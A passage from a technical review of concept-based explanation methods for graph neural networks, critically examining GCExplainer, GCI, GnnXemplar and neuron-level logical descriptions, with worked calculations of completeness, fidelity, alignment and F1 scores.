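Magister and colleagues take a completeness close to the model's accuracy as a sign that the concepts represent the network's reasoning well. But completeness exceeds accuracy on four of the seven datasets, which is a sign that the concepts and the network disagree. This is clearest on BA-Grid, where completeness is 1. The decision tree classifies every test node correctly from its concept, so it disagrees with the network on every test node the network gets wrong.

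For a task with two classes, one can work out how far the scores constrain fidelity, which measures agreement with the network. Let $c$ be the completeness and $a$ the model's accuracy on the same examples. The tree and the network disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. They disagree least if their errors overlap as much as possible, and most if the errors don't overlap at all. Provided that the two error rates add up to no more than 1,

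$$1-(1-c)-(1-a)\ \le\ \text{fidelity}\ \le\ 1-|c-a|$$

For Mutagenicity, the limits are 0.582 and 0.844, so we can't tell from the published scores whether the concepts match the network's answers on fewer than three molecules in five or on five in six. For REDDIT-BINARY, the limits are 0.866 and 0.932.

These limits assume that both scores are computed over the same units. The network makes one prediction per graph, whereas GCExplainer assigns a concept to each node. Magister and colleagues write that the decision tree predicts an input's label from its assigned concept, but that description does not specify how they combined the nodes of a graph. If they scored each node separately, a discussion with 400 users would count 400 times in the completeness but once in the accuracy, and the two scores would not be comparable.

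Small differences in the table also mean little. BA-Shapes has about 140 test nodes, so the gap between 0.964 and 0.956 is about one node.

### When the background takes up the clusters

Completeness was low on BA-Community even though the network classified at least 95% of the test nodes correctly. Magister and colleagues attribute the low completeness to the two base graphs, which dominate the set of concepts even with $k=30$. They point out that the base graphs have 600 nodes in only two classes, while the nodes of the houses are divided among six. But the houses have 800 nodes in total, so the base nodes are in the minority.

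How k-means places its centres probably matters more than the number of nodes. It minimises the squared error, so it uses additional centres where the vectors are most spread out. Nodes in a random graph have very different surroundings, from a single neighbour to dozens, while the tops of two houses have almost the same ones.

A small example with one activation value per node shows the effect. Four house nodes of one class lie at 0, and four of another class lie at 0.2. Four base nodes, all of a third class, lie at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With $k=5$, the clustering with the lowest squared error gives each base node its own cluster and puts all eight house nodes together, for an error of 8 × 0.01 = 0.08. Separating the two house classes would leave three clusters for the four base nodes and raise the error to 2. Predicting each node's class from its cluster is therefore correct for all four base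 nodes but only four of the eight house nodes, so completeness is 8/12 = 0.67. A network could easily classify all twelve nodes correctly by putting a boundary at 0.1 between the two house classes.

This also casts doubt on Magister and colleagues' inference that the network does not clearly separate the top and bottom nodes of houses in BA-Community, which they base on a concept that contains both. A single linear layer follows the clustered vectors, and its predictions are almost always right, so the vectors must contain the distinction. It may be too small for k-means to pick up. Clustering the nodes of each predicted class separately would be one way to test this. Magister and colleagues also consider whether the method works less well when nodes have features, as they do in BA-Community but in none of the other artificial datasets.

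Rare patterns are harder to find for the same reason. *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) compared GCExplainer with a network that learns its concepts during training, using five random initialisations of each. In BA-Shapes, the new network found a rare concept that GCExplainer did not reveal. It consisted of houses that a random edge had attached to the base by the roof. A handful of such nodes adds little to the squared error, so k-means is unlikely to give them their own cluster.

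GCExplainer's completeness in that comparison was lower on BA-Shapes, BA-Community, Tree-Grid and Mutagenicity, by up to about 12%. Part of the difference may be because the two methods explained different networks. Magister and colleagues also name two weaknesses of both methods. Each node can belong to only one concept, and the $n$-hop drawings may include nodes unrelated to that concept.

### Purity and the choice of k and n

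The edit distances in the table come from a small part of the data. Because edit distances take a lot of computation, Magister and colleagues compared only the three neighbourhoods nearest each cluster centre, and only if they had at most 15 nodes. They consider this limit sufficient because all the motifs they expected to find are smaller. But a neighbourhood can also contain part of the base graph, and the neighbourhood of a hub may exceed 15 nodes after a single step.

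The limit probably makes the averages look better than they should, since large and irregular neighbourhoods are the most likely to be missing. BA-Grid has a perfect score of 0, but in the tests of alternative designs on this dataset, the scores for clustering the raw vectors are missing for two of the five layers with k-means and for all five with the two other algorithms. The problem grows with the size of the concept, and by 2026 Magister and colleagues had stopped using this measure for their subgraph concepts because the edit distance was infeasible to compute.

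Even where scores are available, they do not single out the recommended settings. For BA-Shapes, Magister and colleagues recommend $k=10$ and $n=2$ on the basis of these results:

| $k$ | Completeness | Edit distance, $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.810 | 8.375 | 1.000 | 6.000 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 3.500 | 3.375 | 5.500 |
| 15 | 0.956 | 3.455 | 2.417 | 0.000 |

The recommended combination has only the fourth-best edit distance of the nine. Its average of 3.375 is more than half the number of edges in a house, which is six. The best value, 0, comes from $k=15$ and $n=3$, probably because of the size limit. Three steps from a node in a house often lead deep into the base graph, so few neighbourhoods would be small enough to count. Consistent with this, Magister and colleagues found that with $k=10$ the concepts were harder to identify at $n=3$ than at $n=2$, because nodes from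 the base graph cluttered the drawings.

Completeness is a clearer guide to $k$, at least at the lower end. It rises by 15 percentage points between $k=5$ and $k=10$, and the drawings become more specific. The difference in completeness between $k=10$ and $k=15$ is again about one test node, so the argument for 10 is that a user has fewer concepts to look through. Magister and colleagues noticed redundant concepts at higher values of $k$.

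The choice of settings for REDDIT-BINARY depended heavily on the user's judgement. The edit distance was lowest at $n=1$, where it was 2.056 for $k=20$, 30 and 40. But one-hop drawings show only very simple structures, and Magister and colleagues could not easily tell reactions from expert answers. They therefore preferred $k=20$ and $n=2$, even though the edit distance there was 9, the worst in the table. This is reasonable and agrees with their view that the scores should guide the user's judgement, not replace it. However, it also means that the scores don't independently support the settings they chose.

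Completeness cannot depend on $n$, yet in the same results it was about 0.948, 0.937 and 0.940 for $n=1$, 2 and 3. Magister and colleagues attribute the differences to the random starting points of k-means. But nearly the same three values recur for every $k$, which would be unexpected if random starting points were the only cause.

### Other ways of clustering

Magister and colleagues also compared k-means with two other clustering algorithms. Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. DBSCAN groups points that are densely packed and leaves isolated points out. They ran each algorithm on the raw vectors and on vectors compressed by principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE or UMAP. PCA keeps the directions of greatest variation, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep nearby points close together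 in the compressed space.

For BA-Shapes, they listed eight concepts they expected to find. Three are a house seen from its top, middle or bottom node. The other five also take the attaching edge into account: a top node with the edge, and middle and bottom nodes on the near and far sides. They then counted how many of the eight appeared in the drawings for each layer.

| Vectors | k-means, best layer | Hierarchical clustering | DBSCAN |
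|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| PCA | 4 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| t-SNE | 6 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| UMAP | 6 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

By the count of expected concepts, compressing the vectors with t-SNE or UMAP first is slightly better than the recommended design, which clusters the raw vectors. But at the last message-passing layer, k-means had the highest completeness on the raw vectors, at 0.964, compared with 0.934 after UMAP, 0.869 after PCA and 0.810 after t-SNE. Magister and colleagues keep the raw vectors, partly because the best compression method varied between datasets.

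It is also unclear whether the completeness scores and the counts of expected concepts come from the same network. The network described for BA-Shapes has three message-passing layers and one linear layer. The completeness scores cover these four layers, but the counts cover five.

According to Magister and colleagues, hierarchical clustering and DBSCAN found none of the eight concepts because they grouped nodes of the same house instead of nodes of the same type. The completeness scores suggest that this cannot be true of most clusters. If each cluster contained the five nodes of one house, the decision tree could do no better than answer "middle" or "bottom" for all of them, which is right for two nodes in five. Even with every base node correct, completeness would be at most

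$$\frac{300 + 0.4\times 400}{700} = 0.657$$

However, hierarchical clustering scored 0.810 and DBSCAN 0.920 on the raw vectors of the last message-passing layer. Many of their clusters must therefore separate the classes fairly well. The drawings show single houses, but they may not be typical. The number of clusters also differed between algorithms.

On other datasets, hierarchical clustering and k-means had the same completeness, scoring 1.000 on BA-Grid and 0.949 on Tree-Cycles at the last message-passing layer. Magister and colleagues still prefer k-means because its concepts looked more uniform in the drawings and usually had lower edit distances. This is some evidence for k-means, although it depends on a purity score with many missing values.

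The GCExplainer paper also reports clustering the pooled vectors of whole graphs in REDDIT-BINARY. It says this appears to give more complete concepts, but its results for k-means on the raw vectors show the opposite, with completeness between 0.375 and 0.500 at the pooling layers and between 0.924 and 0.969 at the message-passing layers. The paper also objects that a set of entire discussions gives the user too much to look at, and that finding what the graphs have in common would require an additional step.

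### Tissue samples and hypergraphs

Two later papers apply GCExplainer to new kinds of data and change how it presents the concepts. The first, *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (Farace di Villaforesta, Magister and colleagues, 2023), is about cancer diagnosis. It uses 400 microscope images of breast tissue, of which 388 were successfully turned into graphs and the other 12 were left out. Each node is a cell nucleus, with features that describe its type and appearance, and edges connect nuclei that are close together. The network had to classify the tissue as normal, benign, in-situ cancer or invasive cancer. It was right for 80.7% of the test images, and for 89.7% when it only had to distinguish cancer from no cancer.

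Farace di Villaforesta and colleagues describe a whole graph by counting how many nuclei belong to each concept and dividing each count by the largest count. If three concepts occur 40, 10 and 0 times, the image gets the vector (1, 0.25, 0). They then train on these vectors a Logic Explained Network, a small neural network whose decisions can be written as logical formulas. A penalty on its weights removes concepts that contribute little.

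One image of invasive cancer contained 19 concepts, and the formula kept two. Farace di Villaforesta and colleagues interpret the first as cells that are probably dividing and the second as nuclei with an unusually complex structure. Some of the discarded concepts were more common in the image, so this approach does not equate frequency with importance. However, the formula describes the second network, and the first network may have used different evidence. The interpretations are also provisional, because the researchers leave having experts name the concepts to future work.

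The number of concepts was again a compromise. Completeness was highest, at 82.4%, with 256 concepts and fell to 73.5% with 512 under the same penalty. The average silhouette fell from 0.355 with 4 concepts to 0.191 with 512, so the clusters became less distinct. The most complete set was also very large for a doctor to review.

The second paper deals with hypergraphs, in which an edge can join any number of nodes. Such an edge can represent all the authors of an article at once, for example. Su, Duta and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks*, keep the k-means step but replace the $n$-hop drawing. They take the node nearest each centre and search for a small part of its surroundings that is enough to reproduce the network's prediction. The search minimises

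$$\lambda_{\text{pred}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(G_{\text{sub}})\,\|\,f(G)\big) + \lambda_{\text{size}}\,|G_{\text{sub}}|$$

The first term measures how far the class probabilities change when the network receives the part $G_{\text{sub}}$ instead of the full surroundings $G$. The second counts the links between nodes and edges in that part. The user sets the two weights $\lambda$ to favour accuracy or brevity.

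This can make the drawings more informative. In a hypergraph version of BA-Shapes, the drawing for bottom nodes left out the top of the house, which suggests that the network can recognise them without it. In a dataset of scientific articles linked by shared authors, many drawings contained only a single node, so the network was evidently relying on the article's own features. An $n$-hop drawing would have hidden this by including the neighbours.

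Completeness ranged from 0.72 to 1.00 over eight datasets and was always within about five percentage points of the network's accuracy on held-out data. It reached 0.96 on the counterpart of BA-Community with only 15 clusters, so a large background doesn't always crowd out the motifs. The comparison is loose, because both the data and the network were different. Su and colleagues also report an average improvement of 25 percentage points in fidelity over other methods, but for explanations of single nodes, not for concepts. Their drawings show one member of each concept, whereas GCExplainer shows five, so the user can't see whether the members have anything in common.

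## GCI and GnnXemplar: describing the groups and testing the descriptions

GCExplainer gives the user drawings of each group but no way to check the user's interpretation of them. One chemist might call a group "nitro compounds" and another "flat molecules", and the method provides no way to determine which name fits better. In Kazhdan and colleagues' GCI (Graph Concept Interpretation), a person proposes a meaning and a score measures how well it fits the group. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GNNXEMPLAR*, have a large language model write the description, test it and revise it.

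### Turning a guess into a test

In GCI, every guess becomes an interpretation: a function $h$ that takes a graph and returns true or false. "Contains a ring", for example, becomes a short program that searches a graph for a ring. The alignment of an interpretation with a group is the share of the group's members for which the function returns true:

$$q(G_i,h)=\frac{|\{g\in G_i : h(g)\text{ is true}\}|}{|G_i|}$$

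If 45 of the 50 molecules in a group contain a ring, the alignment is 0.9. Repeating this for every group and interpretation produces a matrix with one column per group and one row per interpretation. An expert can look down a column to see which interpretation fits that group best, then refine the interpretations and test them again.

Kazhdan and colleagues form the groups with k-means, as in GCExplainer, but they cluster whole graphs instead of nodes, so each graph belongs to exactly one concept. Magister and colleagues had left this for future work because someone would have to work out what the graphs in a group have in common. An interpretation function can check a proposed property on a thousand graphs without anyone having to look at them, but a person still has to think of the property.

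### Three colours and three extractors

The first experiment uses the dataset of 1,000 coloured graphs described earlier (500 blue, 250 red and 250 yellow). The three interpretations are "has blue nodes", "has red nodes" and "has yellow nodes". Kazhdan and colleagues compared GCExplainer with two weaker extractors made by corrupting its output. One moves a random 20% of the graphs to a different group, and the other shuffles them all across the groups. Both scored much lower than GCExplainer, whose groups were near-perfect.

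The expected scores are easy to calculate by hand. The following figures are such a calculation, not results from the paper, and they assume that the original clusters are perfect and that the moved graphs split evenly between the other two groups. The blue group loses 100 of its 500 graphs and gains 25 from each of the others. The red group loses 50 of its 250 and gains 50 blue and 25 yellow graphs. The alignments are therefore

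$$\frac{400}{400+50}\approx 0.89 \quad\text{for blue,}\qquad \frac{200}{200+75}\approx 0.73\quad\text{for red.}$$

| Extractor | "Blue" in the blue group | "Red" in the red group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% of graphs moved | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Shuffled | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Yellow has the same values as red. The same error rate lowers alignment more for the smaller groups, because they receive more wrongly assigned members relative to their size. The last row matches how common each colour is in the dataset. An alignment of 0.50 is therefore no better than chance for blue but would be twice the chance level for red, so an alignment means little unless we know how common the property is overall.

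The experiment is a weak test of whether GCI can compare extractors. The two weaker extractors are corrupted copies of the first, and their scores fall because random errors lower any average of this kind. Rival methods would make systematic errors, such as merging red with yellow, and might also form different groups.

Kazhdan and colleagues also say that the difference between the extractors would have been much harder to see by looking at the graphs. They didn't test this on users, and it seems doubtful for the shuffled groups, because five random members of such a group all have the same colour only about 3% of the time. But GCI has an advantage over GCExplainer's usual drawings, which show the five members nearest the centre. A graph that the noise has moved in from another cluster will rarely be among those five, so the drawings could look consistent even if a quarter of the group doesn't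 belong there.

### Descriptions that fit everything

Alignment measures whether a description fits the members of a group, but not whether it also fits everything else, so broadening a description can never lower its alignment. For example, "contains at least one node" has an alignment of 1 with every group in every dataset.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, study the same problem for descriptions of single neurons. In their example, if a neuron responds only to pets and we check only the pictures that activate it, "animal" scores as well as "pet". They tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions by adding random false labels, so that each description covered about twice as many inputs as it should. The score that corresponds to alignment did not fall noticeably for any neuron, whereas the F1 score did for 99.8% of them. Only five of the 18 scores passed both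 this test and the opposite one, which removed half of the correct labels.

The neurons came from image and language models, but the F1 score works equally well for groups of graphs. If $G$ is the whole dataset, then

$$F_1(G_i,h)=\frac{2\,|\{g\in G_i : h(g)\text{ is true}\}|}{|G_i|+|\{g\in G : h(g)\text{ is true}\}|}$$

For a perfect red group of 250 graphs, "red" scores 500/500 = 1, while "contains a node" scores 500/1,250 = 0.4. Calculating these scores would add almost no computation to GCI, because the interpretation functions can run on the whole dataset as easily as on one group.

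Kazhdan and colleagues' second experiment shows why this matters. They coloured 500 graphs blue and 500 red, and attached a square of nodes to 80% of the red ones. The four interpretations were "blue", "red", "has a square" and "red and has a square". With two groups, only "blue" and "red" described the groups accurately. With three groups, k-means split the red graphs by whether they had a square, and Kazhdan and colleagues concluded that all four interpretations fitted.

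But if the clusters are perfect, "red", "has a square" and "red and has a square" all have an alignment of 1 with the same group of 400 graphs. The F1 score of "red" is lower, at 800/900 = 0.89, because it also applies to the 100 red graphs without squares. The other two descriptions have the same F1 score because no blue graph has a square, so they are true of exactly the same graphs. To find out which of those two describes the network better, someone would have to make blue graphs with squares and see where the network places them.

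### Groups that the classifier does not need

In the third experiment, colour alone determined the class, with half of the 1,000 graphs blue and half red. Kazhdan and colleagues then coloured one node purple in 15% of the graphs in each class and added a square to a separately chosen 15% of each class. Neither property helped to predict the label, and the network reached 99% accuracy. With $k=4$, each of the four properties still had an alignment above 0.70 with some group, far above the chance level of 0.15 for squares and purple nodes.

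But four exclusive groups cannot represent these properties separately. A red graph with a square belongs to two of the intended concepts, and k-means assigns it to only one group. If all the graphs with squares or purple nodes were in separate groups, the red group would contain only the red graphs with neither property, about 361 of the 500. Its alignment with "red" would still be 1, and the matrix would not show that the other 139 red graphs were in different groups. Fully separating the graphs by colour, squares and purple nodes takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups, so setting $k$ to the number of properties gives too few.

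Kazhdan and colleagues present it as a strength that the extractor finds concepts unrelated to the task. This is useful for discovering patterns in the data. But for explaining predictions it is a reason for caution, because a cluster in activation space does not prove that the classifier uses the property that defines the cluster.

For example, suppose a network gives four graphs the vectors (1, 0), (1, 3), (−1, 0) and (−1, 3). The first number encodes colour and the second encodes whether the graph has a square. The last layer uses only the first number and predicts "red" if it is positive. With $k=2$, grouping the graphs by colour gives a squared error of 9, while grouping them by square gives an error of 4. K-means therefore returns "has a square" and "has no square", even though squares have no effect on any prediction. With $k=4$, every graph has its own group and completeness is perfect,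 although one of the two features that separate the groups is still irrelevant to the predictions.

One way to check is to change the property and see whether the prediction changes. For squares, this would mean adding a square to a graph without one and comparing the effect with that of adding a different four-node pattern. A second check is to run the extractor on the same network with random weights. A square changes how many neighbours some nodes have, so it can affect the vectors before any training. If the squares also form a group in the untrained network, the group is not evidence of anything the network learned.

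Kazhdan and colleagues offer a different measure, interpretation predictability. They train a simple classifier to predict from the network's last layer whether each interpretation holds, such as whether a graph has a square. The two irrelevant properties had lower F1 scores than the colours, which they attribute to the network having no need to retain those properties. Part of the gap may come from how rare the properties are. Answering "yes" every time gives an F1 score of 0.67 for a property that half the graphs have, but only 0.26 for one that 15% have. The last layer may also ignore even a highly predictable property, like the second number in the example.

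### Functional groups and the blood–brain barrier

The most realistic test uses BBBP, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they penetrate the blood–brain barrier. The barrier keeps most drugs out of the brain, so penetration matters for drugs that act on the central nervous system. Kazhdan and colleagues wrote seven interpretations. Six check for chemical groups (hydroxyl, ketone, phenyl, chlorine, fluorine and carboxyl), and the seventh checks for at least one aromatic ring.

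They clustered the molecules of each class separately and computed one matrix per class. Hydroxyl, ketone and aromatic rings aligned strongly with some clusters in both classes. The high scores for aromatic rings are partly due to how the tests are defined. A phenyl group is an aromatic ring, so the alignment for aromatic rings is always at least as high as the alignment for phenyl groups.

The paper reports that chlorine matched no group among the molecules that fail to penetrate the barrier, but that chlorine and hydroxyl both strongly matched one group among those that do. This conflicts with the appendix, which describes a group rich in chlorine and hydroxyl as a single outlier molecule in the class that fails to penetrate. In a group with one member, every alignment is either 0 or 1, so a high value in the matrix may describe only one molecule. Printing the size of each group above its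 column would keep readers from mistaking such a value for a pattern across many molecules.

Kazhdan and colleagues then measured interpretation completeness, which is how well the seven answers alone predict the true labels. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen molecule that penetrates the barrier receives a higher score than one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5. The seven answers reached 0.76 and the graph convolutional network 0.88. Kazhdan and colleagues consider this close, but relative to guessing the interpretations achieve only about two-thirds of the network's advantage:

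$$\frac{0.76-0.5}{0.88-0.5}\approx 0.68$$

The 0.76 is still a good result for seven yes-or-no questions about chemistry, but it is less clear what it shows about the network. The classifier gets only the interpretation functions' answers and the true labels, so it would reach the same score even if the network had learned nothing. Connecting the result to the network would also require measuring fidelity.

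### How GnnXemplar chooses its examples

Armgaan and colleagues designed GnnXemplar for large graphs in which every node has many features, such as networks of scientific papers that cite each other. In such graphs, the same subgraph with the same features rarely occurs twice, and a drawing of everything within two steps of a node can contain thousands of nodes. GnnXemplar therefore describes groups of nodes in words. It is named after exemplar theory in psychology, which holds that people classify new things by comparing them with typical examples they remember.

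The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the trained GNN and record the vector and predicted class of each training node.
2. For each node, find the five nearest training nodes with the same predicted class.
3. Choose exemplars until they represent at least 95% of the nodes. An exemplar represents every node that has it among its five nearest.
4. Give a language model descriptions of the exemplar, of up to 50 nodes it represents and of 50 it does not, and ask for a Python function that separates them.
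5. Run the function, show the language model its mistakes and ask for a better version. Stop when the function is at least 95% accurate on nodes set aside for checking, or after five rounds.
6. Join the rules for each class with "or", and have the language model put them into plain English.

Step 3 uses a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the node that represents the most nodes not yet covered. Suppose node p represents nodes 1 to 6, q represents 1 to 5, and r represents 7 to 9. The algorithm picks p and then r, because q would add nothing new. This avoids choosing several exemplars from the same crowded region. Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. But Armgaan and colleagues prove that the greedy set covers at least 63% as many nodes as the best set of the same size.

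These groups differ usefully from k-means clusters because a node can belong to the groups of several exemplars, and all members of a group have the same predicted class. The shared class ties the groups to the network's output, although distances within a class can still depend on features that the last layer ignores.

Comparing every node with every other takes a long time on a large graph, so Armgaan and colleagues also search for the nearest neighbours of a random sample only. They prove that the sample size needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the size of the graph. To estimate the share of a class that a node represents to within $\theta$, with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to sample

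$$z \ge \frac{(2+\theta)\ln(2/\delta)}{\theta^2}$$

nodes. This sounds more helpful than it is, because the shares are tiny. In a class with 1,000 training nodes, the average node represents five others, or 0.005 of the class. An error no larger than that, with 95% probability, would require a sample of about 296,000. The experiments are more reassuring. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, a sample of 5–10% was enough to reach a fidelity of 0.75 to 0.78, and using every node gave no significant improvement while raising the running time to 690 seconds.

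### How the language model writes a rule

For each node, the language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives the node's features, the share of its neighbours that the GNN assigns to each class at each distance, and measures of how much the surrounding nodes' features differ from the exemplar's. Providing this information instead of the graph itself keeps the prompt short even if a node has thousands of neighbours.

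Armgaan and colleagues give an example from Questions, a dataset from the question-and-answer site Yandex Q, where the task is to predict which users will remain active. The first rule accepts a node if its third feature is above 3.0 and the GNN labels at least half of its neighbours inactive. It correctly rejects all the nodes outside the exemplar's group, but accepts only 46% of those inside it. The language model's feedback is that the neighbour threshold is too lenient and should rise from 0.5 to 0.7. This is the wrong direction, because a stricter condition cannot recover any of the nodes that the rule missed.

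The example shows that the language model can reason badly about its own rule. Because the method runs each rule, the mistake would show up in the score in the next round. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) has a language model explain individual predictions, but its safeguard is weaker. It gives the model the nodes in small batches, then deletes any node the model invented. This ensures that the nodes exist, but not that the reasons given for them are correct.

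Self-correction helped overall. Asking for a rule in a single attempt lowered fidelity on every dataset and made the results vary more between runs. Replacing the exemplars with random nodes also lowered fidelity.

### Fidelity against the baselines

Armgaan and colleagues tested the rules on eight datasets and compared them with three earlier methods. GNNInterpreter generates typical graphs for a class, GCNeuron describes single neurons, and GLGExplainer combines subgraphs into logical formulas. Precision is the share of the nodes a rule accepts that the GNN also puts in the class, and recall is the share of the nodes the GNN puts in the class that the rule also accepts.

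| Dataset | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | Best baseline fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Citeseer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| WikiCS | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.58 | none |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.67 | none |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Questions | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 | none |
| Minesweeper | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

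"None" means that no baseline produced a usable result, usually because the baselines ran out of memory or could not handle the features. All three were designed to classify small graphs, and Armgaan and colleagues adapted them by treating each node's neighbourhood as a separate graph. The comparison shows that methods based on repeated subgraphs transfer badly to large networks, but it doesn't include a method suited to the task, such as a decision tree trained on the same summaries that the language model receives.

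The fidelity scores also need careful reading. On Citeseer, which has six classes, GNNInterpreter has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and a fidelity of 0.50. A rule that accepts every node would get these values if half of the test nodes for each class belonged to it. GnnXemplar's own numbers fit the same assumption. With equal numbers of nodes inside and outside the class, precision $P$ and recall $R$ imply

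$$\text{fidelity}=\tfrac12\left(R+1-\frac{R(1-P)}{P}\right)$$

For WikiCS this gives ½(0.58 + 1 − 0.01) = 0.78, which matches the published fidelity, and the formula comes within about 0.03 of the published value for all eight datasets. So a useless rule probably scores 0.50, and a fidelity of 0.78 probably does not mean that the rules name the right one of ten classes for 78% of the nodes. On WikiCS the rules accept only 58% of the nodes that the GNN puts in a class, leaving the other 42% unexplained. One possible reason is that step 4 trains each rule to reject nodes outside its exemplar's group, including nodes of the same class, which makes the rules narrow.

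Many of the rules also depend on the GNN's predictions for the neighbours. In BA-Shapes, the rule for the top of a house requires links to two middle nodes, and the rule for a middle node requires links to a top node, a bottom node and another middle node. Because the classes are defined in terms of each other, applying the rules requires first running the GNN on the neighbours. In citation networks, where linked papers tend to share a topic, copying the most common predicted class among the neighbours might agree with the GNN quite often. Armgaan and colleagues did not include this baseline, so we cannot tell from the table how much the rest of the rule adds.

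References to neighbours' predicted classes helped reveal an error in the GNN. In Questions, inactive users are mostly linked to active ones, but GnnXemplar's rule for inactive users requires at least half of their neighbours to be inactive. Armgaan and colleagues drew some of the neighbourhoods and found that the GNN was labelling the active neighbours as inactive too, so the rule matched the network's predictions. They suggest that the network learned a shortcut because one class is much larger than the other, but they did not test this by training on balanced data.

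### What the participants preferred

In the user study, 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering each answered five questions. Each question showed a text explanation and a drawn explanation of the same class and asked which they preferred. They chose the text 200 times out of 300, and 45 of the 60 people chose it more often than the drawing. The preference for text was weakest, at 36 to 24, on a question with a deliberately small and simple drawing, where it was not statistically significant.

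This is good evidence that people like the text, but not that they understand the network better after reading it. The instructions may also have favoured the text, because they asked participants to consider whether the explanation would generalise to all the nodes in the class, and a general rule is easier to state in a sentence than to show in a drawing of a particular case. Armgaan and colleagues removed all references to node features from the text to make the comparison fair, so the participants read simpler rules than the ones with the fidelity scores above. Showing people new nodes and asking them to predict the GNN's answers would test understanding directly.

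### Human guesses and machine-written rules

A person can bring in knowledge from outside the dataset. For example, describing a group in BBBP as "carboxyl group" connects it to what chemists already know about acidity and solubility. But GCI can only test descriptions that somebody has thought of. If every alignment in a column is low, the group may be a random mixture or a coherent group that nobody has described yet. This difficulty did not arise in the artificial experiments, because Kazhdan and colleagues had built the data themselves and knew all the right descriptions in advance.

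A language model can try several rules for each of many exemplars, which would tire a person. GnnXemplar tests these rules on nodes both inside and outside the group, so a rule that is always true fails on the outside nodes, whereas it gets a perfect score in GCI. But the rules can use only the information in the summaries. These give the shares of neighbours at each distance but not whether two neighbours are linked, so a rule cannot state directly that a node lies on a triangle.

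The readability of the rules depends on the features. In TAGCora, a citation network whose features are paper titles and abstracts, the rule for papers on rule learning checks for phrases such as "inductive logic programming". In Questions, the features are mostly averages of word vectors, and the rule describes inactive users as having features that closely match those of node 11757, which a reader can't check without looking up the feature values.

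The final translation into English is another weak point, because the fidelity scores measure the Python code. For the rule-learning class, the English version says that a paper qualifies if it contains certain phrases or if a large majority of the papers within one and two citation steps belong to the class. In the code for one exemplar, "a large majority" means more than 80% at both distances. For the other, it means more than 70% at one step and more than 50% at two. A reader following the English could therefore classify some papers differently from the code Armgaan and colleagues tested. GCI avoids this problem if the expert shares the function along with its name. The name alone is not enough, because different programs can define "aromatic ring" slightly differently.

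## Neuron analysis: matching single neurons to logical descriptions

*Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) starts from single neurons, whereas GCI and GnnXemplar form groups first and then look for a description of each group. A neuron is one position in the activation vector. It has one value for every node of every graph, and it "fires" on the nodes where this value is high. The method searches for a logical statement about nodes that is true where the neuron fires and false elsewhere. Armgaan and colleagues later used it as a baseline under the name GCNeuron.

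### Building the descriptions

The user first lists base concepts, which are yes-or-no properties of a node. For the molecules in MUTAG, the list has just under 30 entries, covering the atom's element, the elements next to it, its degree (its number of neighbours) and the degrees of its neighbours. For example, is(N) is true of a nitrogen atom, next-to(O,O) of an atom with two oxygen neighbours, and nb-degree-is(3) of an atom with a neighbour of degree 3. Nodes in the social networks have no types, so the lists for those datasets cover only the degrees of a node and its neighbours.

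The search joins base concepts with AND and OR, and can put NOT in front of any base concept. For example, "is(N) AND next-to(O,O)" picks out the nitrogen atom of a nitro group. The idea comes from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which described neurons in image and language models this way.

### Scoring a description

To compare a neuron with a description, the method turns both into sets of nodes. Let $h_i$ be the neuron's activation at node $i$, $A$ the set of nodes where it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and $C$ the set of nodes for which the description is true. The score for one graph is

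$$\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\in A\cap C}h_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

The first factor is the intersection over union (IoU), a standard measure of overlap that equals 1 when the sets are identical. The second is the share of the neuron's total activation that falls inside the overlap. The method averages the score over all training graphs, tries several thresholds and keeps the best result.

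Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group attached, and it has nine atoms, not counting hydrogens. In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 3 on the nitrogen, 2 on each oxygen, 1 on the carbon that holds the nitro group and 0 on the other five carbons, for a total of 8.

| Description | Best threshold | IoU | Share of activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is(N) | 2.5 | 1/1 | 3/8 | 0.38 |
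| is(N) OR is(O) | 1.5 | 3/3 | 7/8 | 0.88 |
| is(N) OR next-to(N) | 0.5 | 4/4 | 8/8 | 1.00 |
| is(C) OR NOT is(C) | 0.5 | 4/9 | 8/8 | 0.44 |

The first row shows why the second factor is needed. With a high enough threshold, the neuron fires only on the nitrogen, and "is(N)" has a perfect IoU even though it accounts for less than half of the activation. The last description is true of every atom, so it would have an alignment of 1 in GCI. Here it scores badly because nodes where the description is true but the neuron does not fire lower the IoU.

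If a neuron activates on none of a graph's nodes and the description is true of none of them, both factors in the formula are 0/0, and the paper gives no rule for this case. If the program counts such graphs as 0, detectors of rare concepts get low scores. Even a perfect detector of a concept found in 40% of the graphs scores only 0.4.

### Keeping the search manageable

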